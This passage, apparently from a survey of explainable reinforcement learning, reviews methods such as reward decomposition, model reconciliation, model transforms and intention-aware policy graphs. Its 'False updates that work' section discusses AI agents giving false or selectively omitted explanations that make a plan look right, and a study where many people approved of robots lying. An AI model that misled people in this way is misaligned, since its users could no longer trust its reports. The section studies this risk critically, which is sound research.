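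The agent adds up each row and takes the action with the highest sum. The predictions therefore causally affect its choice, as in ESP, but they don't require hand-chosen features.

Towers and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games in which each reward is either 0 or 1 after the usual adjustment of scores, so the expected reward at a step equals the probability of scoring at that step. In Space Invaders, one agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two peaks in predicted reward were sharp, and the later ones spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. In Seaquest, the agent predicted an earlier reward from firing than from waiting, but the two predictions soon converged, probably because the agent would fire a moment later anyway.

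The method shows when a reward will come but not what the agent will receive it for, and it can't separate rewards beyond the last predicted step. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people who read written summaries of such predictions identified an agent's goal 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

### Fitting the method to a trained agent

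Towers and colleagues started with existing agents and used each one as a teacher for a new network with the extra outputs. The new network first learned from a million stored steps of the teacher's play, with a penalty for choosing different actions from the teacher, and then from 4 million steps of its own play.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
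| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The new network learns the timing of rewards from stored experience and new play, not from the original agent's values. This is consistent with Yau and colleagues' claim that an agent's expected future can't be recovered from its values alone.

The doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) suggests two uses for the retrained agent. It can replace the original, or it can serve as an explainer for it because the two have similar Q-values. The first use is safer because the retrained agent's predictions determine its decisions, though the user now has a different agent. As an explainer, the retrained agent can only suggest what the original might have expected. Similar Q-values are weak evidence that the original expected the same outcomes, because two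 agents can both estimate a value of 8.1 while expecting the reward at different times.

In TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues split rewards over time using the same simulated runs that they use for reward components, so they don't have to train a second agent.

### Step-by-step forecasts for a finished policy

The step-by-step predictors that Ruggeri and colleagues proposed as an alternative to rollouts leave the original agent alone. Their method, temporal policy decomposition, divides a general value function into one expected outcome O for each future step h:

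Q_f(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, each O is the probability of the event at that step. The program learns totals over the next step, the next two steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the one after it to get the probability at each step. It can use data from a policy that explores more than the one it is explaining, so it also learns about actions the finished agent would never take.

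One test of the predictors used a taxi with limited fuel. Each move uses one unit, including the one in ten that fails because of traffic, and the taxi loses 100 points if it runs out. With 10 units, the predictors gave a high probability of picking up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finishing the trip at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later. Comparing the two forecasts reveals a threshold in the policy between 9 and 10 units, which would be hard to find in the Q-values.

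In another state, the taxi preferred south to east. Going south would most likely deliver the passenger by step 7, but with about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant a longer trip with a stop for fuel, and the overall risk of running out was similar.

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the predictions are accurate for all actions, because the mean squared errors were below 0.001. But for actions that the taxi wouldn't choose, the predicted probability of a drop-off at a given step was wrong by as much as 0.44, and the predicted probability of a move by as much as 0.78. The averages are low partly because most events have a probability near zero at most steps. Contrastive explanations depend on the predictions for these rejected actions, so a few explanations could be badly misleading.

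The errors were mostly underestimates, since the predictions started at zero. Training the predictors also took 5 million steps, ten times as many as training the taxi.

### Feeling safer near the stairs

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) trains extra predictors alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. A robot might have one for its goal and one for a dangerous staircase. When a user asks why the robot didn't go up, a simulator runs both the robot's chosen route and the route up. The program averages each predictor's output along each route and puts the main differences into a sentence, such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

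The predictors learn from a modified version of Q-learning:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, and taking the maximum treats the agent as if it always chose the next action that brings it closest to source c, even when c is a source of penalties. With the discount factor of 0.5 used in the grid task, a step onto a dangerous object with a penalty of 1 has a value of 1. A step that leaves the agent one move away has a value of 0.5, and one that leaves it two moves away has a value of 0.25.

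These numbers measure how close danger is, not how likely the agent is to come to harm. A robot that always walks safely past the stairs would still have a high stairs value as it passed them. The rule also shares a flaw with HRA's, because each predictor is based on a different future policy. This flaw doesn't affect the agent's behaviour here, since the agent never uses the predictors.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues described the predictors as "outside the black box" and checked how well they matched the agent. Choosing the action with the best balance of positive and negative values reproduced the agent's choice 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% when at least one value exceeded 0.1, and to more than 90% at higher thresholds.

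The match was closer in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where the agent had to find a diamond. The combined values of 15 predictors differed from the agent's own values by an average of 3.13% over nine runs on a single map. These predictors used a different algorithm and learned from the agent's actual play. This may explain the closer match, because values that all describe the same policy should add up to the agent's own values.

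In a study with 81 participants, 86% of those who saw the explanations correctly predicted the agent's next two routes, compared with 55% of those who saw none. Their results did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw either of two other kinds of explanation, both based on Q-values. Participants had to work out which coloured objects were dangerous, and the new explanations named them. The study therefore shows that people learned a useful fact about the task, but it is weaker evidence that the predictors captured how the agent makes decisions.

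### Inside or beside the decision

| Method | What it predicts | Under which policy | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded self-prediction | Totals of named features | The agent's greedy policy | Yes |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Reward at each step | The retrained agent's greedy policy | Yes for the retrained agent, no for the original |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Events or rewards at each step | The finished policy | No |
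| Experiential explanations, grid task | Closeness to each source of reward | A separate policy for each source | No |

The difference shows up when the agent's expectations are wrong. Suppose the taxi from the earlier example had used embedded self-prediction before someone built the new wall. It would still predict a delivery, and that prediction would be part of the reason it kept driving into the wall. A separate predictor trained with the new wall in place would correctly predict no delivery, but it wouldn't explain why the taxi kept going.

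Even when predictions are built into the decision, some may have little effect on a given choice because C gives them almost no weight. Experimenters can measure a prediction's effect by overwriting it and checking whether the action changes. *Prism* (2026) applies this test to a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to a learned concept before choosing a move. A second test replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever a particular concept applied. The most common concept covered 33% of positions, but disrupting it lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Disrupting another, which covered 15.4%, lowered it by 48.2 points. These drops measure how much good play matters in those positions, so a concept's frequency in explanations isn't a reliable measure of its importance.

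### Who chooses the features?

Embedded self-prediction works only if the designer supplies features that are meaningful to people and sufficient for good decisions. Lin and colleagues argue that this requirement is often reasonable because many tasks already have suitable variables. They also say the alternative is usually a picture of important pixels that people have to interpret. They suggest starting with simple facts about how an episode ends, then adding the variables that describe the state or make up the reward.

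More features can make the agent more capable but harder to understand. Explaining one choice by the Tug of War agent with 131 features took 11 groups of charts, even though Lin and colleagues could shorten the list with a minimal sufficient explanation.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing among candidate concepts so that two states share a description only if their actions have nearly the same values under the optimal policy. This requirement resembles Lin and colleagues' condition for convergence. Users can also correct a mistaken concept while an agent of this kind is running, and it then acts on the correction.

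Even with well-chosen features, a prediction may not mean what its name suggests. As with the maze agent's reward component, a prediction named "reaches a door" might respond only to the colour red. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* refers to research on agents that discover their own useful predictions. Nobody would then need to choose features in advance, but someone would have to work out what each prediction was about before using it in an explanation.

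## What if the listener is wrong about the task?

A passenger whose map doesn't show the wall may still be puzzled after hearing everything the taxi's values predict. On that map the taxi only has to drive one square west, so driving north looks like a mistake. An explanation that doesn't mention the wall won't help much.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues based a theory of explanation on such gaps in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Earlier planning programs justified a plan in terms of their own model of the task. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a soliloquy because it ignores what the listener believes. They instead propose model reconciliation, which explains a plan by changing the listener's model until the plan looks optimal in it. They developed the idea for planners, which store a model of the task. A taxi that has only a table of Q-values has no such model,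 so applying the idea to learned policies takes some extra work.

### Two models of one task

A planner's model lists what is true at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, effects and preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible. The cost of a plan in a given model is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinite if the plan is impossible in that model or doesn't reach the goal.

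Let M_A be the agent's model and M_L the listener's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C_min(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent's plan is the cheapest in its own model, so C(π, M_A) = C_min(M_A). The listener needs an explanation if the same plan costs more than necessary in theirs:

C(π, M_L) > C_min(M_L)

An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_L into a new model M′ in which this gap is smaller:

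C(π, M′) − C_min(M′) < C(π, M_L) − C_min(M_L)

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it closes the gap entirely. A complete explanation is contrastive even if the listener names no alternative, because it shows that no other plan would be better. The definition also requires each change to either add a statement that the agent's model contains or remove one that the agent's model lacks.

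### Why the robot takes the long way

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to the far end of a building, and it goes the long way round. The listener is wrong about three things:

| | Listener's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Cost 5 | Cost 5 |
| Corridor | Open, cost 2 | Blocked |
| Does the lift work? | No | Yes |
| Cost of a lift ride | 1 | 10 |

The listener expects the robot to use the corridor, which would save 3. With three differences there are eight possible updates, including no update at all. Four of them leave the corridor open, so the long way still looks too expensive. These are the other four:

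| What the listener learns | Cheapest route in the updated model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor is blocked | Long way, cost 5 | 0 |
| The corridor is blocked and the lift works | Lift, cost 1 | 4 |
| The corridor is blocked and a lift ride costs 10 | Long way, cost 5 | 0 |
| All three facts | Long way, cost 5 | 0 |

"The corridor is blocked" is therefore a complete explanation, and no shorter one exists. But it works only because the listener wrongly believes the lift is out of order. If they later learn that the lift works, the robot's choice will look worse than it did at the start, with a gap of 4 instead of 3. Adding the cost of a lift ride to the explanation prevents this, because the long way then stays optimal whether or not the listener learns about the lift. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction of the listener's model can undo it.

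They define four main kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What it contains | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Full model patch | Every difference between the models | All three facts |
| Plan patch | Differences concerning the actions in the agent's plan | Nothing |
| Minimally complete | The smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal | The corridor is blocked |
| Minimally monotonic | The smallest set that makes the plan optimal and keeps it so | The corridor is blocked and a lift ride costs 10 |

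The plan patch is empty because the listener is wrong only about the alternatives to the long way. In other tasks, a plan patch can contain many differences unrelated to why the plan is best.

The example also shows that a minimally complete explanation can leave out a cause of the agent's choice. If someone changed the cost of a lift ride to 1 in the robot's model, the robot would take the lift, so the high cost is as much a reason for the long way as the blocked corridor is. The shorter explanation can omit this cost only because the listener has a second false belief that happens to rule out the lift. The monotonic explanation includes both causes. It leaves out the fact that the lift works, which makes no difference to the robot's route. (In conversation, though, telling someone what a lift ride costs would probably suggest that the lift works.)

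The problem gets worse when the same robot has to explain several plans. Suppose that on the next day the long way is closed too and the robot takes the lift. Its explanation has to mention that the lift works. A listener who still thinks a ride costs 1 will now wonder why the robot didn't take the lift on the first day.

### Searching through models

To find an explanation, the program writes each model as a set of short statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". It starts with the listener's model and tries each change on its own, then every pair of changes, and so on. Each time, it runs a planner on the changed model and checks whether the agent's plan is now one of the optimal plans. The first set of changes that passes this check is a minimally complete explanation.

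The program can save time by first trying changes that affect the agent's plan or the plan that currently looks optimal. If the explanation needs only one more change, that change must affect one of these two plans, since nothing else could close the gap between them.

The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the agent's model and looks for the largest set of mistakes that the listener can safely keep. In the building example, the listener can keep believing that the lift is out of order, but either of the other two mistakes would make a different route look cheaper. The explanation therefore corrects those two, which concern the blocked corridor and the cost of the ride. If a set of mistakes is unsafe to keep, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

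Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate both searches with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The listener knows none of these rules and sees no reason for the tucking. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is a minimally complete explanation. But if the listener later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because the listener doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

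A monotonic explanation would be that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. This doesn't include the minimally complete explanation. It would work equally well to explain that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues prove that minimally monotonic explanations aren't always unique, and that a minimally complete explanation is never longer than a monotonic one.

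They tested the searches on four problems from each of three standard planning tasks: stacking blocks, operating a planetary rover and delivering packages. They used simulated listeners, whose models they made by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's model.

| Task | Total differences | Minimally complete | Time | Minimally monotonic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10 | 2–3 changes | 12–127 s | 3–5 changes | 305–1,101 s |
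| Rover | 10 | 1–2 changes | 13–105 s | 1–2 changes | 2,018–3,801 s |
| Deliveries | 5 | 4–5 changes | 71–100 s | 4–5 changes | 9–14 s |

In the blocks and rover tasks, the listener needed to hear only a fraction of the differences, but in the delivery task nearly all of them mattered. The plan patches for the rover contained nine or ten of the ten differences and still were not guaranteed to be complete.

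The search time grows quickly with the number of differences, because n differences allow 2ⁿ possible updates. In one blocks problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues tried a faster version that replaces the full comparison with simpler checks, such as whether the plan works in the new model and whether each of its actions contributes to a later step. It usually gave the same answer, but in two delivery problems it stopped after three changes when a complete explanation needed five.

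### How people use model updates

The simulated listeners could always find the optimal plan in their updated model, but real people may not be able to. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, ran two studies with people. Both used maps of a building after a disaster, where rubble had blocked some paths and other paths had opened up.

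In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's outdated map, and they marked changes on the outdated map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans. The 12 people who received only these instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can therefore produce such explanations by themselves, but they seem to prefer saying more when brevity isn't important.

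Most participants agreed that map updates were necessary to explain the plans. They were less sure that the updates were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some pointed out what was wrong with a particular alternative route. Others left out facts the teammate could work out from watching the robot. A teammate who has just seen the robot drive through a passage doesn't need to be told that it is clear, so an explanation given afterward can be shorter than one given in advance.

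In the second study, 27 participants played a human commander with an outdated map. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, but could pass without losing any. They were also warned that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible.

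Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly made the right choice, and most participants said their trust in the robot had grown. But after a full model patch or a minimally complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so someone who believed the robot without checking the routes would have scored as well as someone who checked them. The plan patches are better evidence, because on some maps they showed only that a plan would work, not that it was optimal, and participants generally recognised this.

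A robot can also avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that the listener already expects. The second study included such plans, along with compromises that needed only a short explanation:

| Plan | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the listener's map | 0 | 16 |

Meeting the listener's expectations thus nearly tripled the cost of the plan. Even then, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route on a map.

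### When the listener's model is uncertain

In all these experiments, the program had an exact model of the listener's beliefs. In practice it has to estimate them, and if the estimate is wrong, a minimal explanation may not be enough. Suppose the robot's program has no information about whether the listener thinks the lift works. "The corridor is blocked" is enough for a listener who thinks the lift is broken, but not for one who thinks it works and costs 1 to ride. The monotonic explanation works for both. The program could also ask the listener about the lift first, which might allow a shorter explanation.

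Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, represent the listener's beliefs as statements with weights. The weights determine how probable the listener finds every possible state of affairs. An explanation has two parts, a set of statements ε⁺ to accept and a set ε⁻ to give up. If φ is the conclusion to be explained and P is the listener's probability, both of these must hold:

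P(φ given ε⁺) > P(φ)

P(ε⁺ given that ε⁻ is false) > P(ε⁺)

The first condition requires the explanation to support the conclusion, and the second requires it to remove an obstacle to believing the explanation. One of their examples, adapted to the robot, shows why both matter. Suppose the listener gives the conclusion that the long way is best a probability of 0.5. The program could tell them that the corridor is blocked, and that if it is blocked, the long way is best. The conclusion follows with certainty from these two statements. But the listener is fairly sure that the building passed its inspection and that no building with a blocked corridor passes, so they give the two statements together a probability of just under 0.1. If they stop believing the rule about inspections, that probability rises to 0.5.

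When several explanations are possible, Vasileiou and colleagues score them by how much they support the conclusion and how believable they are:

score = log₂ [P(φ given ε) / P(φ)] + γ P(ε)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much believability counts. With γ = 0.5, the two statements about the corridor score 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. The conditional statement alone is much easier to believe, with a probability of 0.9, but it raises the probability of the conclusion only to 0.55 and scores 0.59. The two statements therefore still score higher, even though the listener finds them hard to accept, so the program's explanation must also include which beliefs the listener should give up.

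Vasileiou and colleagues account for uncertainty only about the listener. As in most work on model reconciliation, they assume that the agent's own model is certain and correct.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) deals with an unknown listener by assuming that the listener's model of the agent has the same structure as the agent's own model but different probabilities. The paper's reinforcement-learning version corrects a different kind of mistake, which is about the policy the agent is following. The listener sees the agent's state s and action a and considers several possible policies. The size of the misunderstanding is −log P(π | s, a), where π is the agent's actual policy and P is the probability the listener gives it. This is zero if the listener is certain of the right policy and about 1.39 if they give it a probability of one in four.

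The program can calculate which message would reduce this number most and send that one. Persiani and Hellström tested the idea on a planning agent in a user study. Participants guessed the robot's intention sooner when it announced the most informative steps of its plan than when it announced steps in forward or reverse order. For learned policies, they propose highlighting the parts of the input that best identify the policy, but report no numerical tests of these explanations.

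One experiment tested a way for a learning agent to make itself easier to understand by acting differently. The program adds a bonus to the Q-values of actions that help a listener identify the agent's policy. Agents had to cross tunnels while walking on cells of a certain colour, and with the bonus they avoided the other colours more often. At the highest setting, a measure of how clearly the behaviour revealed the policy rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels the agents completed fell from 99% to 87%.

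### False updates that work

An update that only has to make the plan look right could be false. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, raise this problem for their own method. In their example, two teammates search a building after an earthquake. One takes a roundabout path because rubble blocks several places. The other has the old map, which shows a direct route through a door on the left. To explain the path truthfully, the first teammate has to report every pile of rubble. Falsely saying just that the door is blocked would explain the path equally well and take less time.

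The original definition of model reconciliation rules this out, because every change must agree with the agent's own model. In that model the door isn't blocked, so the search never includes the claim that it is. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a program without this requirement could deceive people. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, Chakraborti adds that all the misleading behaviours they describe come from slightly modifying algorithms he had developed with good intentions.

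The requirement is a good but incomplete reply, because a listener can't check whether a program follows it. A false update removes the difference between the plans just as well as a true one. It would also pass a test like the second human study, where participants had only the updated map of the building to judge plans by.

True updates can also mislead. After hearing that the corridor is blocked, the listener in the earlier example still believes that the lift is out of order, and the program relies on that belief. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) discusses minimal explanations as possible lies by omission.

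The requirement also guarantees agreement only with the agent's model, which may be wrong. For example, a planning taxi might have an old map that lacks a new wall the passenger can see. Model reconciliation would remove the wall from the passenger's map to match the taxi's. The explanation would accurately reflect the taxi's model, but it would make the passenger's map less accurate.

Another risk comes from programs that learn which explanations satisfy people instead of representing what those people believe. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that such explanations may no longer be true but simply "whatever users find to be satisfying".

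Some people accept false explanations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on a paid online task website to judge the rescue scenarios. Each participant imagined talking to a human teammate, imagined talking to a robot, or judged a robot talking to a human. Many clearly approved of misleading a teammate, and many clearly disapproved. About 60% approved of giving a robot a false explanation. When participants were told that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

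They were much more comfortable with an explanation that was true but had played no part in the decision. In this version, the teammate says that the two halves of the building aren't connected on the upper side, although nobody had used that fact to plan the route. Only 15% objected when the teammate was human. It seems that many people would accept an accurate explanation even if it fails the test of causal role. This matters for learned policies because an explainer can often offer only a fact about the task.

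### Retraining the agent in a different world

An agent with a table of Q-values has no list of preconditions and costs to compare with the listener's, but someone else may have a model of its environment. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, use such a model to work out what the listener has overlooked. Their explainer, a separate program, changes the environment and retrains the agent there. If the retrained agent behaves as the listener expected, the change is a candidate explanation.

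In one example, a taxi needs fuel. The listener expects it to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The explainer removes the walls from its model and retrains the taxi, which still makes the detour, so the walls don't explain it. Next, the explainer lets the taxi drive without fuel. The retrained taxi now heads straight for the passenger, which suggests that the listener didn't know the taxi needed fuel.

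Model reconciliation changes the listener's model until the agent's plan makes sense. Here the explainer changes the environment until the agent does what the listener expected. Finkelstein and colleagues define the problem as follows. M is the environment, A is the agent's learning method, and A(M) is the policy it learns there. The listener's expectation is a partial policy π_L, which gives an action for some of the states. The explainer looks for a sequence of changes T such that

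A(T(M)) chooses the expected action in every state that π_L covers,

and among all such sequences it prefers the one that changes the environment least. If a change merges or renames states or actions, the explainer matches the old ones to the new ones before comparing.

An advantage of this approach is that the explainer needs to know only what the listener expected, not why. But it does need a list of changes that people would understand. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that with arbitrary changes, any policy could match any other. They use changes that researchers had originally developed to simplify planning problems:

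- ignoring part of the state, such as the fuel level
- dropping a precondition, such as the rule that driving requires fuel
- ignoring some effects of an action
- removing chance, so that an action always has its most likely result
- turning each possible result of an action into an action of its own, so that the agent can choose its luck

Retraining the agent for every combination of changes would take a long time. The explainer can save time by starting from the policy it already has and first updating the states that a change directly affects. It can also test changes in groups. If removing all the walls at once makes no difference to the taxi, the explainer doesn't test removing them one by one, although this shortcut can miss the best explanation.

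Finkelstein and colleagues tested these searches in 12 environments, including the taxi with fuel, a slippery frozen lake and two tasks with several agents. They allowed at most three changes and simulated the listeners with a planner that had incomplete information, such as a map without walls. The basic search came closest to the expected behaviour, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the version with all the shortcuts. The faster version's agreement with the expected actions was at least 84% in every single-agent environment.

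This measure shows how well the retrained agents matched the listeners' expectations. It doesn't show how often the explainer found the fact a listener was actually missing, which could have been checked because the listeners were simulated. An explainer can match a listener's expectations by changing the wrong fact. For example, a taxi might also skip the fuel station if driving used no fuel or if the passenger were much closer, and an explainer that tried one of these changes first would give the listener the wrong reason. No people took part, so we also don't know whether people would understand the changes.

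Retraining also tests the learning process instead of the finished agent. The experiment shows that the same learning method would have produced a different policy in a world without the fuel rule. If the rule were removed today, the trained taxi might well keep driving to the station whenever its fuel was low, because its Q-values wouldn't change.

The difference matters when a policy is out of date. A passenger would expect the taxi stuck at a new wall to take the longer way round. An explainer with the current map could retrain the taxi on that map without changing anything, and the new taxi would take the longer way. The shortest explanation would then be empty. The passenger was right about the streets, and the problem is what this particular taxi has learned.

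### Finding rules by experiment

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, leave the agent as it is and learn a few rules about its task by running experiments. Their method explains why the agent didn't follow a plan the user suggests. It needs a source of sample experiences, which can be the agent's own model or just a simulator. It also needs a list of concepts from the user, such as "there is a skull on the left", and a classifier for each concept that recognises whether it applies in a given state.

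Their main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To get a key, the agent jumps over a skull, and its whole plan costs 20. The user suggests walking left instead, which would run into the skull. The simulator shows that this fails, and the program then looks for the missing precondition:

1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed. "No skull on the left" is one of them, since the program also includes the opposite of each concept.
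2. Take random steps from states in the two plans to collect similar situations.
3. Whenever walking left succeeds in one of them, cross out every listed concept that is absent there, because the action evidently doesn't require it.
4. Offer a remaining concept as the explanation. If none is left, report that the user's vocabulary is too small.

If the suggested plan works but costs more, the program looks for a rule about cost. For example, in a modified version of the game where the agent can attack the skull, the rule is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. The program finds such rules by recording the lowest cost it observes when the relevant concepts are present.

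Sreedharan and colleagues also estimate how likely each explanation is to be right. Seeing a concept every time an action succeeds is weak evidence if that concept is nearly always present anyway. Suppose a concept has an even chance of being a precondition, it occurs in a share p of all states, and the classifiers make no mistakes. After n successful actions, each with the concept present, the probability that it is a precondition is

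1 / (1 + pⁿ)

One success raises the probability to 0.91 for a rare concept with p = 0.1, but even 100 successes raise it only to 0.51 for a concept that applies in 99.95% of states.

In tests with four failed plans from Montezuma's Revenge, the program always found the correct precondition within 500 samples. Its confidence was 0.86 for the fourth plan but only about 0.5 for the three on the first screen, because their preconditions were concepts that apply almost everywhere. It still chose correctly because it had eliminated every other concept. Elimination works only if the true precondition is in the list of concepts. If it is missing, the program could choose a concept that usually accompanies it.

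The users' concepts were more varied in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Sreedharan and colleagues added rules, such as one requiring the player to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Students who tried the modified games suggested dozens of concepts, and the program again picked out the correct ones.

Sreedharan and colleagues then tested whether the explanations were useful. In 19 of 20 comparisons, participants preferred hearing about the missing precondition to hearing only which action had failed. In 16 of 20, they preferred a rule about cost to a list of what each step cost. Another group played the Sokoban game with the switch. Whenever they broke a rule, they saw either the missing precondition or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a trained agent.

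| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 s | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 s | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps), although the analysis left out 12 of the 60 participants because they hadn't confirmed looking at the explanation. The saliency maps also highlighted the switch, so people apparently benefited from being told what to do with it.

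These participants learned a rule of the game. They didn't have to predict what an agent would do or say what it was trying to achieve. Like the causal graph of StarCraft II, the rule would be the same for every agent that plays the game.

The method also assumes that the agent's plan is better than the user's. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could switch to the user's plan if it turns out to be at least as good. This is sensible if the user wants the task done, but it leaves the agent's mistakes unexplained. For example, if a user suggested the longer way round to the stuck taxi, the system would switch to that better route without explaining why the taxi kept driving into the wall.

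### Whose model is it?

| Method | What the program changes | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | The listener's model of the task | The planner's own model |
| Mirror Agent Model | The listener's beliefs about which policy the agent follows | The agent's actual policy |
| Model transforms | An analyst's model of the environment | The behaviour the listener expected |
| Symbolic explanations | The listener's model, which the method treats as empty | The agent's model if it has one, otherwise a simulator |

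Only a planner's own model is certain to have guided the agent's choice. If someone deletes the record of a blocked corridor from the robot's model, the robot will plan a route through that corridor, so an explanation that cites the blockage identifies a real cause. For a trained taxi, an explanation drawn from the simulator, such as "There is a wall to the west", is true, but the taxi has no record of the wall to use when choosing an action.

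This may not matter to a passenger who just wants to understand the route, since the wall is what they were missing. It matters more when the agent is wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a listener who disagrees with an explanation could correct the robot's model. If a passenger reports a new wall, a planning taxi can add it to its map and immediately find another route. A taxi with only a table of Q-values has no map to correct, so the passenger's information can't help until someone uses it to train the taxi further.

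## Can an outside observer infer what the agent intends?

The methods so far all need something from the people who built the agent, such as its Q-values, its reward code or a simulator to run it in. Someone auditing a company's taxis may get none of these, and would then have to work out what each taxi is trying to do just by watching it drive.

People constantly guess at purposes from behaviour, and a few observations are enough to make a wrong guess look convincing. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) propose a way to test such guesses against a large record of behaviour.

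### Counting what the agent does

Their test case is the video game Overcooked, in which two agents share a kitchen. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and take it to a serving point. The method has five steps:

1. Describe every state by predicates, which are simple statements such as "the agent is holding soup" or "the pot is empty".
2. Watch the agent, here for 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. For each description s, count how often the agent takes each action a and which description s′ comes next. These frequencies estimate P(s′, a | s), and together they form the policy graph.
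3. List some candidate desires. A desire d is an action together with the states in which it counts, such as "interact" while holding soup and facing the serving point.
4. For every state, compute I_d(s), the chance that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire.
5. Choose a commitment threshold C between 0 and 1, and ascribe the intention to the agent wherever I_d(s) reaches it.

Earlier policy graphs covered only the first two steps. They could show the conditions in which an agent tends to move north, but not what it intends to achieve by doing so.

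The fourth step works backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire. Everywhere else, the chance is an average over what the agent has been seen to do next:

I_d(s) = sum over a and s′ of P(s′, a | s) × I_d(s′)

Suppose a cook is holding soup. In 70% of the observed visits to this state, it stepped towards the serving point, where its chance of serving the soup is 0.9. In the other 30%, it turned back towards the onions, where the chance is 0.2. The intention to serve is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so the cook counts as intending to serve the soup if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

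The calculation stops at the first fulfilment. Otherwise it would give the expected number of soups the cook goes on to serve, which can be more than 1.

### What, how and why

To answer "what do you intend to do?", the program lists every desire whose value reaches the threshold. In one example, a cook stands at a finished pot with an empty dish, and the program answers that the cook intends to serve soup, with a value of 0.82.

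The program answers "how?" by repeatedly moving to the next state with the highest value. The cook will fill its dish, step right, step down and serve, while the value rises from 0.82 to 0.89 and then to 1. This route is the most favourable, but it may not be the usual one. A second version samples routes according to the frequencies in the graph and counts a route as a failure if the value drops below the threshold at any point.

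The program answers "why this action?" by calculating how much the action is expected to raise the value. In the earlier example, stepping towards the serving point raises it from 0.69 to 0.9, a gain of 0.21, and turning back lowers it by 0.49. If no action in the answer has an expected gain, the program checks whether the action was a gamble that had some chance of helping, like buying a lottery ticket.

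These gains are hard to interpret because the graph measures them against the agent's own usual behaviour. The two changes in the example must cancel out (0.7 × 0.21 = 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147) because 0.69 is the average of the values that follow. If the cook always stepped towards the serving point, the state's value would already be 0.9 and the step would have no expected gain. The explanations are therefore weakest for the agent's most dependable behaviour. For example, the program's explanation for why the cook with the empty dish fills it is a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01.

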